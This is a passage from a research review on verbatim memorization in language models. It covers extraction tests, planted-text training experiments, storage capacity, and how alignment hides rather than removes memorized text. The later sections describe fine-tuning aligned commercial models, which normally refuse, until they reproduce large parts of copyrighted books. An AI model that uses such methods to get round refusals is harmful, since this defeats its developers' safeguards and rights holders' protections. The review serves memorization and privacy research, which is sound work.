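1. Cut the text *s* after token *i*. Repeat this for every possible cut, from after the first token to just before the last.
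2. At each cut, calculate the model's average probability for the true remaining tokens, *p*(*i*), as a geometric mean.
3. Let the model continue from the cut and record the share of tokens it gets right in the correct position, *m*(*i*).
4. Average the results over all the cuts, giving short prefixes more weight: η = average of [(|*s*| − *i*) / *i* × *p*(*i*) × *m*(*i*)].
5. Multiply the score by the length of the text and round up to get the required number of prompts: *P* = ⌈η × |*s*|⌉.

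In a 20-token quotation, a cut after two tokens has a weight of 9, while a cut after 18 has a weight of about 0.1. The text counts as memorized if its score is above zero and an automated search over token strings finds *P* prompts that each produce it exactly. A score of 0.2, for example, would require 4 prompts. The prompts must also differ enough from each other by a standard measure of sentence similarity. The search gets ten attempts per text, or 2*P* if that is more.

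The required number of prompts rises with the score because Dang and Mohaisen want more outside confirmation for stronger signs of memorization. The test is therefore easiest for texts with the weakest signs, and a 20-token text with a score of 0.01 needs only one prompt. The requirement varied little in practice. On 900 web passages from the Pile, it averaged 2.62 prompts, and most passages needed five or fewer.

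The best evidence for the test is a comparison with paraphrases. Dang and Mohaisen had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro change at most two words in each quotation. By their test, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized 84% of the originals but only 3 of the 95 paraphrases. The search found no prompt for any of 1,000 random token strings, at any model size. Unlike Schwarzschild and colleagues, they did not test ordinary sentences written after the model's training.

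They also report that with this model, an average of 90% of search attempts succeeded for memorized quotations and only 10% for the others. A statistical test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below one in ten billion. But this does little to validate the method, because the method sorts the quotations into the two groups by the success of the search, which would produce a similar gap even if success were random.

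The test's result also depends on how good the search is. When Dang and Mohaisen used a faster version, 6 fewer quotations counted as memorized by the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 8 fewer by the 12-billion-parameter model.

An experiment on parts of quotations suggests that the original search misses prompts too. Any prompt that produces a whole quotation must first produce its first half. But when Dang and Mohaisen tested only the first halves of 77 quotations that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized in full, 11 did not count as memorized. Either the search missed prompts that must exist, or the shorter text needed more prompts than the longer one, and neither would be a good reason to call the half less memorized than the whole.

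Dang and Mohaisen do not say how long their prompts were. ACR requires a prompt shorter than the text, but a multi-prefix prompt could be long enough to contain much of it. Dang and Mohaisen found that more than 82% of the prompts had little similarity to the quotation they produced, which suggests that most did not contain much of it. But the similarity measure was built for ordinary sentences and may be less reliable for strings of unrelated tokens.

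The theory behind the multi-prefix test conflicts with the ratio that Tiwari and colleagues proposed, under which a suffix scores as less memorized if it is probable after many unrelated prefixes. Although Tiwari and colleagues drew prefixes at random and Dang and Mohaisen searched for prompts that produce the suffix, a model that recites a famous line with very little prompting could easily pass the multi-prefix test and fail the ratio test. The multi-prefix result would be more relevant to a copyright holder, because the model can output the line whatever the ratio is.

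The multi-prefix test takes less computation than ACR because it doesn't look for the shortest prompt. Testing a text of up to 30 tokens takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. The search can stop as soon as it has enough prompts, and for the quotations it needed an average of 3.76 attempts with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. It still takes far more computation than prefix completion, which only generates one short continuation.

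### Opposite trends on the same quotations

The table compares prefix completion with the multi-prefix test. The last two columns show the average share of search attempts that succeeded, for quotations that count as memorized under the multi-prefix test and for the rest.

| Pythia model | Prefix completion | Multi-prefix | Search success, memorized | Search success, not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
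| 160M | 67% | 20% | 60% | 1.8% |
| 410M | 76% | 40% | 75% | 3% |
| 1.4B | 73% | 71% | 87% | 6% |
| 6.9B | 55% | 84% | 90% | 10% |
| 12B | 46% | 83% | 75% | 4% |

As with the multi-prefix test, ACR showed more memorization in larger models. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the four models from 410 million parameters upward and found that both the average ratio and the share of quotations with a ratio above 1 rose with size. However, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had memorized 47% of the quotations according to ACR and 71% according to the multi-prefix test.

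With the 12-billion-parameter model, at least 35 of the 95 quotations must have passed the multi-prefix test and failed prefix completion. If most of these passes are correct, the model can produce most of these quotations, but not from their own opening words. The paraphrase experiment supports this for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. When Dang and Mohaisen searched for prompts that would produce the paraphrases, the model often produced the original quotation instead. It did so at least once for 94 of the 95 quotations, although it completed only 55% of them in the prefix test.

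Up to 6.9 billion parameters, the success rate rose for both groups of quotations, which could mean that larger models had memorized more, or that a well-chosen prompt can steer them more easily towards any plausible sentence. The search failed on random strings, so it can't make a model produce arbitrary text, but random tokens are a much harder target than a sentence. Running the paraphrases at every size would be a better check. Dang and Mohaisen ran them only at 6.9 billion.

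The agreement between ACR and the multi-prefix test is also weaker support than it appears, because both used the same kind of search on nearly the same quotations and the same models. If the search works better on larger models, both tests will show a rise with model size.

Dang and Mohaisen suggest that the multi-prefix rate may have saturated at the largest model sizes. The difference between 84% and 83% is a single quotation, while changing the search method changed the result by six or more. The data can't show whether the rate levels off, keeps rising slowly or begins to fall.

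### The reversal on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia text from the Pile, the multi-prefix rate fell as model size increased, from about 5% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model to about 2% for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models. The 5% rate matches what Schwarzschild and colleagues found with ACR at the same model size.

Dang and Mohaisen suggest that larger models understand long prose better and so rely less on memorizing its exact wording. This conflicts with the surveys of Pythia's training data, where larger models memorized more. Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison of model families also found that prose usually made up a larger share of the memorized text in larger models.

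The drop from 5% to 2% may be only noise. Dang and Mohaisen do not say how many Wikipedia passages they tested. If they tested about 100, the difference is roughly three passages. The drop would reach two standard errors only with about 300 passages per model, assuming the results are independent.

The search may also have trouble with longer texts, since the prompt must lead the model through every token without an error. Even on short quotations, it succeeded less often with the 12-billion-parameter model than with the 6.9-billion-parameter one. If larger models get higher scores on the same passages, they also need more prompts to pass, but the same should have happened with the quotations, where the rate rose. Running the prefix completion test on the same passages would show whether the text or the multi-prefix test causes the reversal.

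### Other evidence on famous texts

Several other studies found that larger models recall famous text better or recite it more readily. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, asks a model to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models more often gave the familiar ending anyway, which the paper attributes to a preference for repeating memorized text. This is almost the reverse of the Pythia result. But the task measures how strongly a model prefers the familiar ending over an alternative, so it doesn't show how many quotations the model has memorized.

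*Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) found that the amount of copyrighted text that models reproduced grew roughly linearly with model size, and that models reproduced more from popular works. The models' training data was not available, so the study used a work's popularity as a stand-in for how often it appeared in that data.

Nikolić (2026) made the largest comparison in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, where he tried to estimate the size of commercial models from how well they had memorized famous texts. He gave 19 open models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. The models came from several developers and had between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A single index of their accuracy predicted their size closely, with an R² of 0.95.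 When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two.

Predicting one word is a much weaker test than reproducing a suffix, and larger models predict words better even in texts they have never seen. Nikolić tried to correct for this by including in his index each model's accuracy relative to its accuracy on four obscure recent works, but the index also includes the uncorrected figures. This may be why model size predicted the results much better here than in the measurements of whole books, where models of about 70 billion parameters had memorized anywhere from 27% to 84% of *Pride and Prejudice*. His results still make it unlikely that famous texts are a general exception to the effect of size.

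### Why larger models might fail to complete a quotation

If the larger Pythia models can still produce the quotations, something else must stop them from completing the opening words correctly. There are at least three possible reasons, and no one has tested any of them on these quotations.

- **Variant wordings.** Famous quotations circulate in many versions. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves print Hamlet's line both with and without a comma after the first "be". A larger model may have learned several versions and complete the prefix with one that differs from the test set.
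- **Other continuations.** The opening of a famous line also appears in jokes, titles and essays that continue differently. When Carlini and colleagues accepted any continuation found in the training data, the rate for passages with 100 copies roughly doubled. A larger model may know more of these alternatives.
- **Exact-match scoring.** A model may produce every word correctly and then write a closing quotation mark or a semicolon where the test expects a full stop. This would matter most if the suffix is only a few tokens long.

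All three would explain why the search-based tests don't show the same fall, because the search selects prompts that lead to the exact version in the test set. But each would explain the trend only if it affected larger models much more than smaller ones. The paraphrase experiment is some evidence against the variant-wordings explanation, since the 6.9-billion-parameter model kept producing the test set's version. However, those prompts may have favored that version, because the search had selected them for a sentence that differed from the original by at most two words.

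A rerun could easily test these explanations, because the Pythia models and their training data are public. It would need to cut every quotation at a stated point, such as the middle, and publish each model's output. It should also calculate the probability of the exact suffix, and repeat the test on the paraphrases to show how many completions come from predictability. If the probability of the exact suffix rises with model size while the greedy rate falls, greedy decoding is hiding memorization. If the exact probability falls but the total probability of near copies and known variants rises, the problem is exact matching.

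If memorization had really declined, all of these measures would fall, including the total for variants. Researchers would then need to repeat the test on another model family, such as GPT-Neo or OLMo, and on longer famous texts, such as speeches and poems, which have room for a 50-token suffix.

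## Training experiments with planted text

It is hard to find out how often a famous quotation appeared in a model's training data, or in how many wordings. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting chosen passages in the data a known number of times. They train models of several sizes on this data and test each model on the planted passages, with similar passages left out of training as a control. These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of model size, although most also change something else along with it.

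### Faster memorization and less forgetting

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), training models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia for many passes. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top choice given the text before it, which is a much easier test than reproducing a whole suffix. Larger models needed fewer passes to get 90% of the tokens right, even when models of different sizes used the same learning rate. Differences in learning rate therefore can't fully explain the result.

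To study forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained a partly trained model once on a batch of new text, then resumed training on the ordinary data. The share of tokens in the batch that the model predicted correctly dropped quickly and then leveled off, and it stayed higher in larger models. They concluded that larger models forget less. But larger models also predict more tokens correctly in text they have never seen, and the measure does not subtract those tokens. This objection applies less to the result on speed, because a model would not correctly predict 90% of the tokens in prose it had never seen.

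Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, supported the finding that larger models forget less, but found no sign that they memorize faster. They took saved copies of Pythia models and calculated how training on other text would change each model's predictions for passages it had memorized. In larger models, the other text did less to erase those passages. However, they studied only sequences that each model could complete by the end of training, so they could compare when models memorized those sequences but would not detect a larger model memorizing many more in the same time.

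### Continued training from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Democratizing AI*. They continued training existing models because training one with hundreds of billions of parameters from scratch is too expensive for most researchers. The seven models were TinyLlama 1B, three Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and three Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion).

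The researchers randomly divided long Wikipedia pages into four groups of 200. Each model trained on one group once, another four times and a third six times, while the fourth served as the control. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of each page and checked whether it reproduced the final 50 tokens exactly.

Models with up to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of the pages on average, even after six passes. After six passes, Llama 2 70B had memorized 47% and Llama 3.1 70B 67%. The 70-billion-parameter models memorized about 5% of the pages, or roughly 10 of the 200, after a single pass. Singh and colleagues call this "catastrophic memorization" because removing duplicates from the training data would not prevent it.

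The jump appears within both Llama families, so it is hard to attribute to differences in the original training data. But the two 70-billion-parameter models differ by 20 points, which shows that something other than size also matters a lot. Both models had the same number of passes, so the difference probably comes from their earlier training.

That earlier training also makes the single-pass result less alarming. Wikipedia was certainly in Llama 3.1's training data and very probably in Llama 2's, so a model might already have given a page's ending a fairly high probability, and one more pass could have been enough to make it the greedy output. The experiment shows how little extra training a 70-billion-parameter model needs to recite a page, but it can't show the effect of a single exposure to new text.

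The exact-match test may also make the change look more abrupt than it is. In the earlier example, a model that gets 90% of tokens right completes 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. At 98.5%, it does so about 47% of the time. A steady improvement in token accuracy could therefore look like a sudden new ability between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues had no models between those sizes, so the shape of the curve there is unknown.

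The 405-billion-parameter model had already memorized more than 10% of the control pages before the experiment began, far more than any of the smaller models. Yet it memorized the new pages more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models did. Singh and colleagues suspect that the training settings caused this, because they used the same settings for every model and very large models probably need different ones. They also ran the experiment only once on the largest model, compared with three times at 70 billion parameters and five times at the smaller sizes. The result is therefore weak evidence that memorization slows down at extreme sizes. The shared learning rate may also have suited memorization at 70 billion parameters unusually well.

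### Books planted in training from scratch

Training from scratch removes the problem of earlier exposure. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 2% came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and the rest from educational web text. They planted 500 book excerpts of 8,192 tokens for each level of repetition, from 1 to 128 exposures.

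They scored the output with Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the true suffix, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the suffix. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18. The table shows the average scores for 500-token suffixes after 500-token prefixes.

| Exposures | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
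| 16 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Xu and colleagues estimated that substantial recall took about 64 exposures at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 3 billion and 16 at 8 billion. The difference was even larger for very long passages. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model, given only the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts. The 3-billion-parameter model did this for 3 excerpts, and the smallest model for none.

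Xu and colleagues trained the largest model with a lower learning rate, a shorter warmup and ten times the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models shared the same settings, so the drop from 64 exposures to 32 between them is clearer evidence of the effect of size. A lower learning rate and stronger weight decay should normally reduce memorization, so these differences probably don't explain why the largest model memorized most.

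Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three exposures. Fitting a power law to their three estimates gives about four, but neither number is reliable with so few points. Still, the estimate is roughly consistent with Singh and colleagues' results at 70 billion parameters, where a few passes were enough for many pages.

Batch size also had a clear effect. A model's weights change once per batch, so larger batches mean fewer changes for the same amount of text. When Xu and colleagues raised the batch size of the 1-billion-parameter model from about half a million tokens to 2 million, Rouge-L rose by up to 0.15 for the most repeated excerpts. Developers often choose different batch sizes for different models, which is another reason comparisons between model families are hard to interpret.

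### The effect of the passage's position

In the same models, recall depended strongly on where in the planted excerpt the prefix came from. Each excerpt filled the context window, the stretch of text that a model can process at once. Recall was high when the prefix came from the very start of the excerpt, but it fell sharply when Xu and colleagues skipped even a modest number of tokens before taking the prefix. They call this positional fragility and suggest that models use the first tokens in the window as an anchor for retrieving the rest.

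The effect of prefix length also depends on where the prefix starts. Carlini and colleagues had found that longer prefixes extract more text, but here, when the prefix came from the start of the excerpt, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models recalled most after only about 50 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model did well with short and long prefixes alike. When the prefix came from later in the excerpt, longer ones helped at every model size, but never enough to match recall from the start. Larger models had this drop in recall too, and with prefixes that began 64 or 128 tokens in, the 3-billion-parameter model recalled slightly more than the 8-billion one.

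Biderman and colleagues took their prefixes from the start of each training sequence, probably the easiest place to find memorized text. A tester who doesn't know where the developer split the training data into sequences will mostly start in less favorable places.

Xu and colleagues then tried to use the effect as a defense. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with text from other books and left the rest unchanged. Even after 256 exposures, Rouge-L for the repeated part stayed at about 0.18 in both the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

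But the larger model had learned a great deal about the text. Its perplexity on the true suffix, which is roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.5 after 256. The smaller model's fell only from 41 to 15. At a perplexity of 3.5, the larger model would almost never produce 50 correct tokens in a row, so sampling would not extract the passage either. A prompt that places other text before the prefix, as in training, might work better.

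### Random insertion in the Hubble models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built Hubble, a set of open models for research on memorization. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, varying model size and the amount of training data independently. They planted book passages, recent Wikipedia text, invented biographies and test questions, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the items that appear 0 times are a fair control. They also trained matching models without any planted text.

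At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one on every task, and its memorization was detectable with fewer copies. On nearly every task, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the planted items less than those trained on 100 billion, even though both saw each item the same number of times. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution.

Memorization also depended on when the planted text appeared in training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than if the copies had been spread throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early, but they tested this only at 1 billion parameters. If larger models forget less, early placement may protect the text less well in them.

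The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave Wikipedia passages a measurably higher probability after 4 copies, but its rate of exact completion rose only at 16. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, cites Hubble as evidence that word-for-word memorization takes substantial repetition, and adds that apparent cases of memorization after one exposure are often templates or common phrases. The claim about repetition fits the results for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but Hubble has no model at the sizes where Singh and colleagues saw memorization after a single extra pass.

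### Changes in training that can outweigh size

Goldfish loss is one way to train a model without teaching it to recite. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict every token in a passage, but Goldfish loss gives it no feedback on some of the tokens, and skips the same ones each time the passage appears. The model then has to guess those tokens when it tries to recite the passage, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

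When Singh and colleagues repeated their experiment with Goldfish loss, memorization in the 70-billion-parameter models fell to about the level of the control pages. Xu and colleagues used a mild version that left 2% of tokens out of the loss. After 128 exposures, most excerpts scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L with the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, while scores with the model trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

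The largest test used Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' technical report, found that average recall of planted Gutenberg passages stayed at the level of unrelated text in both models, even after 128 exposures and with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. Some of this may be because the planted text was diluted among 15 trillion training tokens. Only 22 of the 10,672 passages tested had a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works that also appear many times on the web, such as the Bible, the US Constitution and Shakespeare's plays. Small differences in formatting change which tokens Goldfish loss skips, so a model can learn a token from one copy even if the loss skips it in another.

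The order in which a model sees the parts of a passage also matters. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, studied a method for teaching models to insert text, for example in the middle of a computer program. The training software cuts a document in two places and moves the middle part to the end, so that the model learns to write that part from the text on both sides.

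Von Arx and Dieudonné trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same sources, one in the normal order and one with fill-in-the-middle training. They planted 2,810 book excerpts at each of 12 levels of repetition, from 1 to 128 copies. They counted a 32-token suffix as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%. The normal model had 3,279 extractable suffixes and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230, about 1% or less of those tested. Among excerpts repeated 128 times, however, the fill-in-the-middle model had more. Its training software had cut each copy in different places, which von Arx and Dieudonné think slowed memorization at first but let the model recover more short spans later.

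They repeated the comparison with 1-billion-parameter models, but exact extraction was too rare to be useful. Measured by Rouge-L, the smaller models recalled less under both methods. Prefixes from the beginning of an excerpt again worked much better than random ones, so the position effect is not limited to the models of Xu and colleagues.

Planted text can also mislead if it differs from the text a tester cares about. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted secrets while fine-tuning models at OpenAI. If the training input already contained a secret, a model could learn to copy it from the input and still fail to recall it when it was no longer there, even after many repetitions. If the model had to predict the secret from the surrounding text, recall could become reliable. For the same number of copies, changing when a secret appeared or which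 other secrets appeared with it also changed the result. An exposure threshold such as "16 copies at 8 billion parameters" therefore describes one experiment and may not apply to other text.

### How much a model can store

Completion tests count memorized passages, which differ in how much information they contain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how many bits of information a model holds about its training data. They began with random strings, which a model can predict well only by memorizing them, because general knowledge doesn't help.

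Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token drawn this way carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits they would need to write down the strings with the model's help. The fewer they needed, the more the model had stored:

bits memorized = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data using the model.

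As the researchers added random strings, the total amount memorized rose until it reached a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity. The ceiling grew in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 1 million parameters could hold about 3.6 million bits, or some 5,100 random strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

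With real text, a model also saves bits by knowing the language. Morris and colleagues call this part generalization and the rest unintended memorization. To separate them, they use a reference model trained on much more data, which stands in for general knowledge of the text. For a passage *x*,

unintended memorization = log₂ [max(*p*(*x*), *r*(*x*)) / *r*(*x*)],

where *p* is the probability from the model under test and *r* is the probability from the reference model. If *r* = 2⁻²⁰⁰ and *p* = 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the model has 50 bits of unintended memorization. If the model finds the passage no more probable than the reference model does, the result is zero. The answer to a sum may thus count as generalization even if the sum was in the training data, because a good reference model could work it out.

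Morris and colleagues applied this approach to carefully deduplicated web text. Unintended memorization of a typical sequence rose with model size and fell as the training set grew. Prefix completion showed the same pattern. Models trained on very small sets completed every training sequence from a 32-token prefix, but models trained on enough data completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones. Generalization could then explain all the successful completions. This does not mean that commercial models' completions come only from generalization, because ordinary training data still contains many repeated passages.

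### The arithmetic for a 6.9-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model the size of Pythia 6.9B could store

6.9 billion × 3.6 = 24.8 billion bits, or about 3.1 gigabytes.

The model's training data, the Pile, is about 825 gigabytes. The model's capacity is about 0.4% of that, so it could have memorized only a small part of the data.

The memorization rate can still be higher than 0.4%. In the survey by Biderman and colleagues, this model completed about 1.5% of the training sequences. The same share of all the text would be 12 gigabytes, four times the estimated capacity. The two figures are compatible for two reasons. A memorized software license that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times toward the memorization rate, but the model has to store it only once. Most text is also partly predictable, so a model needs fewer bits to store it than the file takes up on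 disk.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain at this scale. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, about 345 times smaller than Pythia 6.9B, and trained them on the same strings for a million steps. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites lower figures from earlier work on memorized facts, about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, these estimates range from about 0.7 to 3.1 gigabytes, far smaller than the Pile.

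### Why one passage can become safer as models grow

A larger model can store more in total but less about each passage if its training data grows faster than its capacity. The table illustrates this at 3.6 bits per parameter, with invented numbers of distinct passages.

| Parameters | Passages | Total capacity | Capacity per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 million | 3.6 billion bits | 360 bits |
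| 10 billion | 10 million | 36 billion bits | 3,600 bits |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | 36 billion bits | 36 bits |

Suppose a model must store 300 bits, in addition to what it can predict, to recite a typical passage. The 1-billion-parameter model has room for all 10 million passages. With the same data, a model ten times larger has far more room than it needs. But if the developer also collects 100 times as many passages, the larger model has only 36 bits for each, too few to recite most of them. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation for OLMo 3's lower memorization rate.

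However, no model divides its capacity evenly, and frequently repeated text takes up much more than its share. Dilution reduces memorization of a text only if the number of copies stays the same while the rest of the data grows. That is realistic for a private email that occurs once, but a larger collection of web pages will usually contain more quotations from a bestseller and more pirated copies of it. Llama 3.1 70B could therefore memorize much more of some famous books than Llama 2 70B did, despite having a much larger training set.

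## The same models before and after alignment

Most of the planted-text experiments tested models that only continue a text, but most people use aligned models through a chat window. An aligned model often declines to continue a passage, or replies to it instead, and the passage then counts as not memorized in the prefix completion test. Researchers have tested the same models before and after alignment to find out whether alignment removes memorized text. In most of these comparisons, they could still retrieve much of the text from the aligned model.

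### Why a refusal passes the test

When the model refuses or gives a helpful reply instead of continuing the prefix, its output differs from the true suffix starting at the first word, so the test doesn't detect memorization. The chat template's markers make a reply more probable than the suffix.

Refusal training makes phrases such as "I can't" more probable at the start of an answer, which leaves less probability for the first token of the suffix. It may have little effect on the probabilities of the remaining tokens, because a typical refusal example contains a request and a refusal, not the passage itself.

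The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a 50-token suffix. Each probability assumes that all the earlier tokens are correct. The last row describes a model whose memory of the passage has weakened throughout.

| Model | First token | Each of the other 49 | Rest of the suffix, once begun | Whole suffix | Greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.9 | 0.99 | 61% | 55% | memorized |
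| After refusal training | 0.02 | 0.99 | 61% | 1.2% | not memorized |
| Weakened throughout | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 in 39 million | 1 in 43 million | memorized |

After refusal training, greedy decoding starts with a refusal, so the model passes the prefix completion test. But if the output began with the correct token, the model would still reproduce the other 49 without error 61% of the time (0.99⁴⁹). Even without being given that token, the model would have a 90% chance of producing at least one exact copy in 188 random samples.

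Greedy decoding still reproduces the passage from the weakened model because each true token remains the most likely one, although random sampling would almost never produce the passage. In this example, the greedy test detects memorization in the model that has lost much of the text but not in the one that retains nearly all of it.

Under exact matching, a model could also pass by changing one word in each passage. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this kind of result an "illusion of compliance", meaning the model appears not to have memorized a text that its weights still contain.

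### Separating the training from the template

Dang and Mohaisen measured the effects of alignment training and the chat template separately, using their multi-prefix test on the 95 famous quotations. They tested three base models, then the aligned version of each, with and without its template.

| Model | Base | Aligned, no template | Aligned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.1% | 89.5% | 20.0% |
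| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 37.9% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.4% | 82.1% | 68.4% |

(For Mistral with the template, the paper's text gives 22.0% and its chart 24.2%. The chart is probably right, because 24.2% is 23 of the 95 quotations and 22.0% does not match any whole number.)

Training alone raised the number of memorized quotations by 7 for Llama and 12 for Mistral, and lowered it by 7 for Qwen. Adding the template then lowered the number by 66 for Llama and by 13 each for Mistral and Qwen. Comparing only the base model with the finished chatbot would not separate these two effects. For Mistral, they nearly canceled out, so the total fell only from 24 quotations to 23.

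The changes from alignment training are too small to say much about whether it makes quotations easier or harder to retrieve. Switching to a faster search method changed the result for Pythia by 6 to 8 quotations, about as much as training changed the results for Llama and Qwen. An aligned model could also score higher partly because the test requires fewer prompts when a model is less confident about a quotation. But most of the quotations were still retrievable from Llama and Qwen after training.

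The effect of Llama's template is much too large to be noise, but refusals may not account for all of it. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the aligned Llama 2 model writes "Sure! Here's a famous quote" before the quotation. A test that requires the output to match from the first token would record no match because of this introduction, even though the quotation follows.

Dang and Mohaisen describe the template as a defense and suggest that auditors test aligned models without it. That makes sense for measuring what the weights contain, but the rates with the template are closer to what a chatbot's user could retrieve. Even those rates are not low, at about one quotation in five for Llama and two in three for Qwen.

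Similarly, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) found in *Alpaca against Vicuna* that instruction-tuned models could reveal at least as much of their training data as base models when another language model wrote the prompts.

### Why reinforcement learning may leave memorized text in place

Many developers align models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. Next, they train a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, they adjust the main model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

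In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues followed training examples through these stages. They worked mainly with Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model, and 6,554 computer-generated Python programs, some containing invented file paths with people's names. They counted an example as memorized if the model's output was within a 10% edit distance of the true text but the output of a control model that had not trained on these programs was not.

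Most examples that the model had memorized during fine-tuning were still memorized after reinforcement learning. This is probably because reinforcement learning uses only the prompts from its training examples, not the true continuations, and penalizes the model for moving too far from the probabilities it had after fine-tuning. Nothing in this process pushes the model to forget a memorized text unless the reward model happens to give that text a low score.

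Models can also memorize the data used to align them, which may be sensitive. Pappu and colleagues found that the final model was unlikely to memorize data used only to train the reward model. Memorization was more likely when the main model was trained directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

This experiment is more informative about alignment in general than about refusals, because ordinary requests to a code completion model don't call for a refusal. The memorized examples also came from the fine-tuning data rather than the much larger original training set.

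### Llama 3.1 405B at three stages

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who deleted passages from training data.) They tested three versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which were the base model, the aligned model that Meta released, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami. None of the test books were in the fine-tuning data.

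They measured how much of each book the model's outputs covered:

1. Divide the book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and have GPT-4o summarize each one.
2. Give the tested model each summary and draw 100 random outputs.
3. Mark every run of at least five consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book.
4. Remove phrases that were already in the summary, and drop any run that is now shorter than five words.
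5. Divide the number of marked words by the length of the book.

The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, and its longest unbroken covered stretch was 2,680 words. The aligned model's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data was all in English.

Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment hides memorized text without removing it. The base model's result supports this, because the model could produce the text before fine-tuning. The size of the drop from base to aligned model is less certain. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the two models may have needed different prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

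Fine-tuning did not bring the scores all the way back to the base model's highest level. Alignment may have erased some of the text, or the fine-tuned model may still contain text that these prompts did not retrieve.

### Three commercial models and 81 books

The same study covers OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, for which comparison with a base model was impossible or unaffordable. All three normally refuse requests for long extracts from copyrighted books. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them to expand summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 books by 47 authors. The fine-tuning data was other work by the same author for 30 of the books, and only Murakami's work for the other 51.

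Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and no shared run was longer than 26 words. The model followed the summaries but wrote its own sentences. Liu and colleagues ran the full baseline only on GPT-4o because of the cost, but they report that the other two models behaved the same way in preliminary tests. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35.2% for the books by the same author and 48.5% for the other books.

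The table shows six books from the group where the models had been fine-tuned only on Murakami. The last column gives the longest run of matching words in a single output.

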